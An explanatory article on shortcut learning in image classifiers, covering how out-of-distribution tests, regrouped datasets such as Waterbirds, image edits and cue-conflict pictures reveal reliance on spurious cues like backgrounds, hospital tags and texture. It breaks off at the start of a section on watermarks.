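# Detecting overfitting to spurious cues with out-of-distribution tests and saliency maps

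## How can a model pass its test and still have learned the wrong thing?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "cow". It learns its rules from thousands of labelled photographs, and anything in those photographs that helps to predict the label can become part of the rules. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that has learned to detect grass will label ordinary cow pictures correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grassland but fail on a cow at the beach. A network may also label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) provides test images for a similar error with dogs, in which a classifier names the wrong breed because that breed appeared against the same background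 in training.

The grass is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. The animal is the intended feature, the one the designers want the model to use. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious cue, passes the usual test and fails when the cue no longer correlates with the label. Researchers look for shortcuts in two main ways. They test the model on pictures where that correlation is absent, such as cows on sand, or they compute a saliency map, which scores each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the prediction. The usual test cannot detect shortcuts because of the way developers make it.

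### What the usual test measures

Training a classifier means adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on the training examples. A high score on those examples proves little, since a program that merely stored every picture with its label would score perfectly. Developers therefore set aside some examples at random before training and score the finished model on them. The random split means that both sets follow the same distribution, so about the same share of cows appear against grass in each. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., and a test on these held-out examples is an i.i.d. test.

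*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a good result on a held-out test as a guarantee of average performance only on future data from the training distribution. The random split that makes the test fair also puts the training set's spurious cues in the test set, so a model that identifies cows by the grass around them can score as well as one that recognizes the cows themselves. Outside the laboratory, new data seldom follow the training distribution exactly, and Geirhos and colleagues repeat another researcher's description of the assumption that they do as "the big lie in machine learning".

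### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues treat a trained model as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and sort all such rules into four sets, each contained in the one before. They illustrate this with a toy task, telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller than the stars.

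The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer 'star' whenever there is a white pixel." That rule fails even on the training images because both shapes contain white pixels.

Some rules that get the training images right capture nothing general. The extreme case is a program that stores every picture. These rules fail on held-out images from the same source, which is overfitting in the narrow sense.

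The third set contains the rules that also pass the i.i.d. test. The toy task has at least three such rules: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. An i.i.d. test of any size cannot distinguish them, because all three give the right answer on every image the source produces.

The innermost set contains the intended rule, which for most people is shape. That rule still works when the drawings move or change size. Shortcuts are the rules in the third set that fall outside the innermost one. The innermost boundary depends on what people want from the model, as Geirhos and colleagues concede, and the training images don't show where it is.

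They then trained a standard neural network with three fully connected layers on the task. It easily sorted new images like those in its training set, but did no better than random guessing on images where position no longer went with shape. A rule based only on location would be expected to do the same, since it is right half the time when position carries no information about shape. A network that counted white pixels would have passed this test, and detecting it would have required a test with randomised sizes.

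A test like this is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Its data differ systematically from the training data but still have a well-defined right answer. For example, a star in the wrong corner should still be labeled a star. White noise wouldn't qualify because it has no right label.

The location rule isn't simple by human standards. The network had to combine height and side, because both shapes appear at the top and at the bottom, on the left and on the right. The architecture made location easy to learn. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so a star in a new corner is an almost unrelated input. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut.

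### Why "overfitting" covers both failures

The location rule does not overfit by the narrow definition, because it passes the held-out test. Researchers who study spurious cues often use the word more broadly. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), a study of the image features behind classifiers' predictions, warns that a classifier relying on spurious correlations would overfit "when applied to real world data". *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also uses the word for models that learn spurious patterns from biased data.

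It makes sense to use "overfitting" in the wide sense, to mean learning patterns that hold in the training data but not where the model is meant to work. A memorised speck of noise and a patch of grass are both such patterns, and they do the same damage. In practice, they differ in how easily developers can detect them. Developers routinely watch for a gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy, which a memorising model shows, but a model that has learned a shortcut may not show one.

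Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is spurious if the aim is to classify by the bird's own characteristics, but if the aim were to classify by habitat, the water would be relevant and the plumage would be spurious. The paper also separates cues by origin. Waterbirds appear on water more often, so even a perfectly representative sample would contain that cue. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures comes from how the data were collected, and better collection would remove it.

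Definitions of "spurious" still vary. Jiang and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues object to such definitions because a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. The toy task supports their objection, because location predicted the label on every training image.

### Two ways for data to change

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it meets later. For shortcuts, it matters a great deal what has changed. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) separates the possibilities by writing the frequency of a label as a sum over the values of some other attribute, such as background:

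p(label) = Σ p(label | background) × p

One kind of shift alters p, how often each background occurs. The other alters p(label | background), how background and label go together.

A shortcut can keep working on very different-looking inputs if its link to the label stays the same. Suppose half the pictures in a training set show grass and half show sand, with cows in 95% of the grass pictures and camels in 95% of the sand pictures. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right 95% of the time. If grass then appears in only one picture in ten, but each background keeps the same mix of animals, the rule is still right 95% of the time. If the backgrounds instead stay evenly split, but cows and camels appear equally often on each, the rule's accuracy drops to 50%.

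Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) use coloured shapes to illustrate distribution shifts in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. The pairing of colour and shape changes if the training set has only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test set mixes colours and shapes freely. The mix of inputs changes if red shapes are scarce in training or blue ones are missing. The paper also notes that real shifts often occur together. For example, in a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the test pictures come from new camera sites, and the number of pictures per species is uneven.

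Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turn a similar distinction into measurements. They consider only features that do not determine the label. Diversity shift adds up the probability on features that occur in one dataset and never in the other, then halves it. Correlation shift concerns the features z that occur in both:

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

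p and q are the training and test distributions, and the sum runs over the labels y. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The second change in the cow and camel example, with the backgrounds still at half and half, scores 0.45 for correlation shift and zero for diversity shift. A complete reversal of a perfect cue would score 1 for correlation shift. Ye and colleagues' standard example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where colour is strongly correlated with the label in training and the correlation is reversed in the test.

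### Why networks take shortcuts

For a model to learn a spurious cue, the data must first contain one. Training can then reduce the pressure to learn anything else. Classifiers are usually trained to minimise a penalty called cross-entropy. With two classes, the penalty on one example is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the model's score in favour of the correct class. The example's push on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is 0.5 when the model is undecided and less than 0.007 once m reaches 5. An example that the model already classifies confidently therefore still affects training, but very little. If the model learns early on to classify most cow pictures by their grass, those pictures then do little to push it towards learning the animal.

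*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect on a small network and two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap that made the horizontal coordinate sufficient, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting did not make it use the vertical coordinate again. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two coupled features, that strengthening the stronger feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one.

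When several features predict the label equally well, networks are fairly consistent in which one they use. In the synthetic datasets of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), every feature fully predicted the label, and networks relied only on the simplest. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports a typical order of preference among equally valid cues, with colour ahead of orientation.

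Networks can favour a less reliable feature because it is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the rival feature 85%, but the rival's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the rival more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and more layers made it worse. In images, size had a similar effect. ResNet-18, a common image network, favoured the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller shape's colour was the more reliable guide to the label. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why models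 rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

Geirhos and colleagues think more data rarely cures the problem. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a more conditional answer. It models a learner as choosing the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting the bits to describe the rule and the extra bits for each label the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose the grass rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bit per picture, while the animal rule takes 1,000 bits and needs no extra. The learner then prefers the grass rule up to 9,000 pictures and the animal rule beyond that. In the paper's experiments on coloured digits, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

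On this account, more data of the same kind won't stop a network from relying on a cue that is always right, as in the star-and-moon images. More data can also do harm. Some of the digit images carried watermarks that were hard to learn but highly predictive, and with enough examples the networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermark. This evidence comes from small artificial images whose features separate cleanly, which is rare in natural photographs.

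D'Amour and colleagues found that models with the same design and training data can have equal i.i.d. scores but learn different shortcuts, even if their training runs differ only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance choices. Showing that one model avoids a shortcut therefore doesn't show that another trained with a different seed will avoid it too.

### The horse behind the name

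Researchers often call this behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof, and a commission of 13 people found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and used blinders to vary whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He had been responding to the people watching him, who tensed slightly as his taps neared the right number and relaxed when he reached it. Tests in which Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer could not show whether he was doing arithmetic or reading faces.

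## How do you build a test that exposes a shortcut?

A test for shortcuts works like Pfungst's experiments with Hans. The tester changes how a suspected cue correlates with the label, then compares the model's new score with its i.i.d. score. Test designs differ in how much else changes along with the cue and how much the tester must know about the cue beforehand.

### What counts as a good test

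Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good OOD test. It must have a clear distribution shift and a well-defined right answer, which are both already part of the definition, and most current models must do poorly on it.

People can't always see a distribution shift, so Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier to tell the old dataset from the new one. If it does better than chance on held-out examples, the datasets differ, though not necessarily in the cue the tester has in mind.

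They want difficult tests because there are endless uninteresting ones and time is short. Their example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of common-sense reasoning questions designed to allow fewer shortcuts than the free conversation of the Turing test. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers found more shortcuts in the questions than the designers had foreseen. Those shortcuts were the flaw in the test, and the high scores were only a reason to look for them.

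A test of a single model should not have to be difficult to count as sound. If a classifier recognises cows as well on sand as on grass, that is good evidence that it does not depend on grass. Keeping only the tests that models fail would also lead readers to think shortcuts are more common than they are.

Choosing images by difficulty can make it unclear what a test measures. CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs, is divided into easy and hard sets according to the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The hard set was meant to reveal reliance on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the paper's saliency method attributed errors to the background about equally often in both, at 6.23% and 7.26%. The hard images also differed in other ways,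 such as pose and scale.

Difficulty matters when researchers use a test to compare ways of repairing models. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that ordinary training must fail on some groups of such a benchmark, and that different repair methods must get different scores. They also expect similar benchmarks to rank the methods similarly. On ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy varied across groups with a standard deviation of only 0.65 percentage points, which leaves a repair method little to improve. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, the standard deviation was 12.65 points. Even benchmarks with large gaps between groups can rank methods differently. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another benchmark, NICO++.

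### Collecting data from a new source

The simplest design is to collect the test data somewhere else. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the pneumonia rate there. Such a test keeps the task the same, but the patients, machines and staff habits may all change.

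A tester can use data from a new source without knowing the cue or even suspecting that there is one. But a fall in accuracy doesn't show what caused it, and the cause may not be a shortcut. If the new source keeps the link between cue and label, a model that relies on the shortcut will still pass, as the one that used grass to tell cows from camels did.

Some collections allow a larger shift between training and test images. With PACS, for instance, a tester can train a model on one style of picture and test it on another, such as cartoons. A larger shift makes more cues unreliable at once, but it also adds more differences unrelated to them. ObjectNet, a test set for object recognition, instead includes controls that let a tester separate the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint.

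### Regrouping the data by cue and label

A tester who suspects a particular cue can often build a test from existing pictures without editing them. Each picture needs two labels, its class and the value of the cue, and pictures that share both labels form a group. For example, pictures of dogs and cats, each either on grass or indoors, form four groups. The tester then changes how many pictures come from each group.

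Suppose that dogs and cats are equally common, that 95% of the dogs are on grass and that 95% of the cats are indoors. An i.i.d. test set then consists of 47.5% dogs on grass, 47.5% cats indoors, 2.5% dogs indoors and 2.5% cats on grass. A balanced test set has 25% of each. In a reversed set, 95% of the dogs are indoors and 95% of the cats are on grass. The same group accuracies determine the score on all three:

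accuracy = Σ (share of group g in the test set) × (accuracy in group g)

Worst-group accuracy ignores the shares and takes the lowest figure:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of (correct answers in g) / (pictures in g)

A pure grass rule, "grass means dog, indoors means cat", is always right in the two common groups and always wrong in the two rare ones. A more realistic model might use both the animal and the background, and correctly classify 99% of dogs on grass, 60% of dogs indoors, 99% of cats indoors and 62% of cats on grass. Its i.i.d. score is 0.475 × 99 + 0.025 × 60 + 0.475 × 99 + 0.025 × 62 = 97.1%. The table also includes a model that ignores the background and is right 94% of the time in every group.

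| Model | i.i.d. test | Balanced | Reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure grass rule | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Uses animal and background | 97.1% | 80% | 62.9% | 60% |
| Ignores the background | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The model that ignores the background ranks last on the i.i.d. test. The balanced score corrects the ranking but can still mislead on its own, because a mediocre model that is right 80% of the time in every group would also score 80%. Accuracy in each group distinguishes models with the same balanced score.

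A reversed test gives the most striking result when a model depends heavily on the cue. Guessing between two equally common classes is right half the time, so a score far below 50% means that something is systematically leading the model to the wrong answer. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), Hu, Sang and colleagues trained six networks to classify celebrity photographs by gender, using pictures in which hair colour was correlated with gender. Average accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3% on pictures with the opposite pairing. In a separate experiment, with blond and black hair in training and brown and grey hair in the test, it fell only to 87.8%.

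Hu and colleagues also recommend testing at several strengths of correlation. In their experiments, accuracy changed little when the link between hair colour and gender shifted slightly, but dropped sharply as the shift approached its extreme, so a single test with a mild shift could have missed the problem.

Rare groups make these measurements noisy. A random i.i.d. test set of 2,000 pictures would contain about 50 dogs indoors. If the model's true accuracy p on such pictures is 60%, the standard error with n = 50 is

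√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. A 95% range around 60% would run from about 46% to 74%. Taking the minimum also pulls the result down, because it favours whichever group was unlucky. With 50 pictures in each of the two rare groups, whose true accuracies are 60% and 62%, the lower measured figure would average about 57%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pictures.

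Regrouping requires knowing the cue and having a label for it on every test picture. A small classifier trained to recognise the cue can supply missing labels. When nobody knows the cue, Hu and colleagues propose clustering. They ran images of coloured digits through a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and used its internal features to sort the images of each digit into eight clusters. They then combined the clusters, in order of size, into eight datasets. A network trained on one of these scored 97.8% on held-out images from the same dataset but averaged 43.2% on the other seven. With a different training dataset, accuracy fell by less than two points. Clustering can produce a useful test without cue labels, but someone still has to look at the clusters to find out what separates them.

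### Waterbirds, a regrouped dataset in full

Steinmann and colleagues take their landbird and waterbird example from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started with bird photographs that came with an exact outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbirds", and every other species as "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (an ocean or lake) or a land background (a bamboo or broadleaf forest).

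In the training pictures, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The test pictures break that link, with half of each kind on land and half on water. So do the validation pictures, which developers use to choose training settings. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the size of every group:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
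| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Of the 1,284 waterbirds in the test set, 642 are on land, so an accuracy of 60% on that group has a standard error of 1.9 points. With the training proportions, only about 64 would have been on land, and the standard error would have been about 6 points. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the groups because they made the pictures themselves. They point out that a developer would usually have to split off validation data from the skewed training set, which makes it harder to choose settings by worst-group accuracy.

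The reported average weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training pictures, which makes it comparable to an i.i.d. score. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of those pictures, so a model could misclassify them all and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, using standard training. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. It classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The network had fitted those exceptions without learning a rule that worked reliably on new ones, so it both overfitted in the narrow sense and relied on a spurious cue. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, accuracy was still 93.8% on average but only 6.7% in the worst group.

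Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which reduces the loss of whichever group has the highest. The network reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% on average, so the pictures in that group are not simply too hard. The method required a group label for every training picture and careful limits on how closely the network could fit the data.

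Worst-group accuracy describes one trained model and its settings, not the architecture in general. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and got a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. When they removed the 240 training pictures with mismatched backgrounds, it fell to 33.4%. The test was the same, but the network no longer had any training examples that contradicted the background rule.

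Pasting birds onto new scenes lets the tester control the background but makes the images somewhat less realistic. *SpurLens* (2025) warns that models that handle both images and text may make mistakes on Waterbirds because the pictures look artificial.

Grouping test pictures by one cue can also hide the effect of another. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) built a version of Waterbirds with a second cue, a watermark that matched the label in 90% of the training pictures. A network trained in the usual way classified 91.9% of test pictures correctly when only the background disagreed with the label, 97.3% when only the watermark did, and 66.5% when both did. A tester who knew only about the background could have missed most of the problem. With k two-valued cues, there are 2^k combinations of agreement and disagreement to check, so the number of pictures needed grows quickly.

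### Changing the cue in the same picture

Regrouping compares different pictures, and dogs photographed indoors may differ from dogs on grass in breed, distance or lighting. Editing avoids these differences by comparing each picture with a copy in which the tester has added, removed or swapped only the cue.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a measure for this design, the spurious score. They work with cues that they planted in the training data themselves, for instance by pasting a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. Let c be the cue, j the class it went with in training, and f(x) the class that the model predicts for input x. Then

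spurious score = P( f(x with c added) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

The condition after the bar leaves out inputs the model already assigns to class j, since the cue couldn't switch those. Suppose a tester has 1,000 X-rays without the tag and the model assigns 800 of them to classes other than j. If adding the tag moves 720 of the 800 to class j, the score is 720/800 = 0.9. A model that relied only on grass would score 1, because adding grass to any indoor picture it had called a cat would change its answer to dog.

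Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as reliant on a cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score stayed below 0.1 for every class and cue they tested. The wide gap gave them clear cases for their experiments, but a model in ordinary use could easily score between the two thresholds.

Another common measure is the drop in accuracy between clean and edited copies. *SwordBench* (2026) measures this drop on pictures with words printed over them. The words affected CLIP but not DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. An accuracy drop includes every new mistake, whereas the spurious score counts only switches to the class associated with the cue. A tag that covers an important bone may therefore lower accuracy without raising the spurious score much.

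Any large edit can disturb a model, so the tester also needs placebo edits, which apply the same operation without changing the cue. In a background test, a placebo edit replaces one forest with another. Alavi found that milder controls are not enough. His procedure flagged edits that moved a model's score for the correct class more than harmless pixel changes did, and it wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits. It flagged none when he used placebos of the same operation as the comparison instead.

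A test that counts only switched predictions can miss redundant cues. Suppose the animal adds 3 points to a model's score for the right class, and the background and a watermark each add 2 when they agree with the label and subtract 2 when they don't. When both agree, the score is 7. Changing either one alone gives 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, which is still positive, so the prediction stays right. Changing both gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the prediction is wrong. In an experiment with eight such cues, Alavi found that a test based on switched predictions detected none of them in three of five training runs, while a test based on changes in the model's score found all eight.

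An edit can fail by leaving the cue in place or by changing the right answer. In Alavi's experiments with automatically generated edits, only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check had changed the background from one type to the other. If only 30% of the edits work, even a model that relies only on the background will get a spurious score of about 0.3. When Alavi trained a second network to make the edits, it painted over the object, and CLIP, acting as the checker, still accepted 79% to 92% of the results. Changing the prediction after such an edit is not an error. It is therefore worth having a person inspect a random sample of the edited pictures.

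Agarwal and colleagues edit images to separate the effect of the background from other influences. They started with 50 photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They also made copies that varied the scale, viewpoint, position or orientation, so a tester can compare the effect of a new background with that of, say, a smaller object.

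A tester can edit a cue only if they know it well enough to draw it or remove it, and the spurious score also requires knowing which class the cue accompanied in training. Researchers who plant a cue already know both. In datasets such as Shift-MNIST, the training images contain pixels that reveal the class, and the test images don't. The drop in accuracy measures how readily a type of network learns that cue, but it provides no information about a model that someone else has already trained on other data.

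### Setting two cues against each other

The last design puts two cues that point to different classes into one picture. Geirhos and colleagues show a cat whose outline is filled with the texture of elephant skin. People see a cat, while standard networks tend to classify the picture as an elephant. The tester counts how often a network's label matches each cue. If a network labelled 70 of 100 pictures like this "elephant", 20 "cat" and 10 something else, then 70 of the 90 labels that matched either cue, or 78%, would have matched the texture. People can take the same test, so it is easy to compare a network with human vision.

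The tester must know both cues and be able to vary them separately. People must also agree on which cue is the intended feature, because the count alone shows a preference, not an error. The result also depends on how strongly each cue appears. Filling a faint outline with a vivid texture biases the result towards the texture, much as Hermann and colleagues' networks favoured the larger of two shapes. A network that follows the texture and answers "elephant" every time doesn't necessarily ignore the outline, and may still use it when there is no texture.

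## What have these tests found in image classifiers?

Most of the best-known results date from 2018 to 2022, when ResNet-50 was a typical network to test. Researchers have since repeated some of the same tests on larger models, which usually score better, and newer tests have found cues that people can't see.

### New places: wildlife cameras and hospitals

A camera trap stays in one spot and takes a picture when something warm or moving passes, so its background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the scene. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as coyote and bobcat. They trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network, on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites.

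The network misclassified 19.06% of the pictures from familiar sites and 41.04% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal and retrained the network, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping halved the gap, from 22 points to 11, but the error rate at new sites was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones. The boxes include some vegetation, and lighting and camera angle also differ between sites, so the test doesn't establish how much of the remaining gap is due to the background.

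Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) warned in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because of new backgrounds and unfamiliar species. They proposed finding the animals with a general detector and then training a classifier on a small set of local labels. *WildIng* (2026) combines the 2018 pictures with pictures from the African savanna to study shifts between regions.

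*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the hospital study that Geirhos and colleagues describe. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays.

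They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

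On a pooled test set from the NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931, far higher than at either hospital alone. A model can raise its AUC on the pooled test by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. AUC is based on pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, and in about 73% of these pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all those pairs right, does no better than chance on the roughly 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, and gets the remaining 2% wrong. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, even though it uses no information about the patient's lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

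A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Pneumonia classifiers were then trained on datasets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital, to test whether they would use this information. When the rates were equal, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, the pooled score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This experiment is better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because it changed the suspected cue and kept the hospitals the same.

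The network trained on both hospitals still had the highest score in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% range for that score runs from 0.745 to 0.885, so the ranking is uncertain. But there is no evidence in the results that pooling the data made the network worse at new hospitals. The shortcut made the pooled score a poor guide to how well the network would work elsewhere.

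Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't rule out the problem. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), an earlier version of the study, points out that some scanners may serve intensive care and others outpatients. The direction of the X-ray beam can also be a cue. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), a classifier trained to be insensitive to that direction did better at outside hospitals than a standard one.

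### Swapping backgrounds on ImageNet

Moving to a new site changes many things at once, but Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed only the background. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. The new backgrounds came from pictures of the same class in the Mixed-Same test set, and from pictures of a random class in Mixed-Rand. Mixed-Same controls for the effects of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between the two sets measures how much a model depends on a suitable background.

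A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Without Mixed-Same as a placebo, the whole 19.9-point drop from the originals to Mixed-Rand would have looked like a background effect, but only 6.0 of those points came from changing the background's class. Much of the rest probably came from rough edges and other traces of the editing. For a ResNet-50 trained only on pictures from the nine classes, the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand was 14.3 points.

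Backgrounds alone carry a lot of information about the label. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed classified about 40% to 50% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the network predict the background's class. A typical background is much less harmful than these worst cases. Even the most effective insect background fooled the network on only 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

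Xiao and colleagues varied the size of the training set sixteenfold. Larger sets raised accuracy on every test but barely changed the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Training on all of ImageNet reduced it much more, and they could not explain why. The gap almost disappeared when they trained a network on Mixed-Rand pictures, in which the background carries no information about the label.

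Later models score much higher on Mixed-Rand. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.9% for a large version of CLIP. With that score, CLIP could still have lost up to 8.1 points to mismatched backgrounds, more than ResNet-50's gap of 6.0. But its accuracy rose only to 95.2% when Rubinstein and colleagues replaced everything around the object with grey. They used the correct label to choose which object to keep, so this is close to the best that removing the background could achieve. On these nine broad classes, a misleading background no longer lowers a strong model's accuracy much.

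### Texture against shape

The cat with elephant skin comes from a larger experiment by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 such pictures by transferring the texture of one image onto the shape of another, using 16 everyday categories. They started only from images that all four networks had classified correctly, so each network had already recognised the object in its ordinary form. They also showed the pictures to people for 300 milliseconds each and told them that no answer was right or wrong.

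Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly gave the texture. Their share of shape answers was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

One likely reason is that classifying ImageNet pictures doesn't require much knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the outline of most objects. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full network. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The patch network's top-five accuracy on these pictures was only 10.0%.

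A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. The preference for texture must therefore have come largely from the training pictures. Training only on repainted pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs gave an accuracy of 76.7%.

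### The watermark on the cartons

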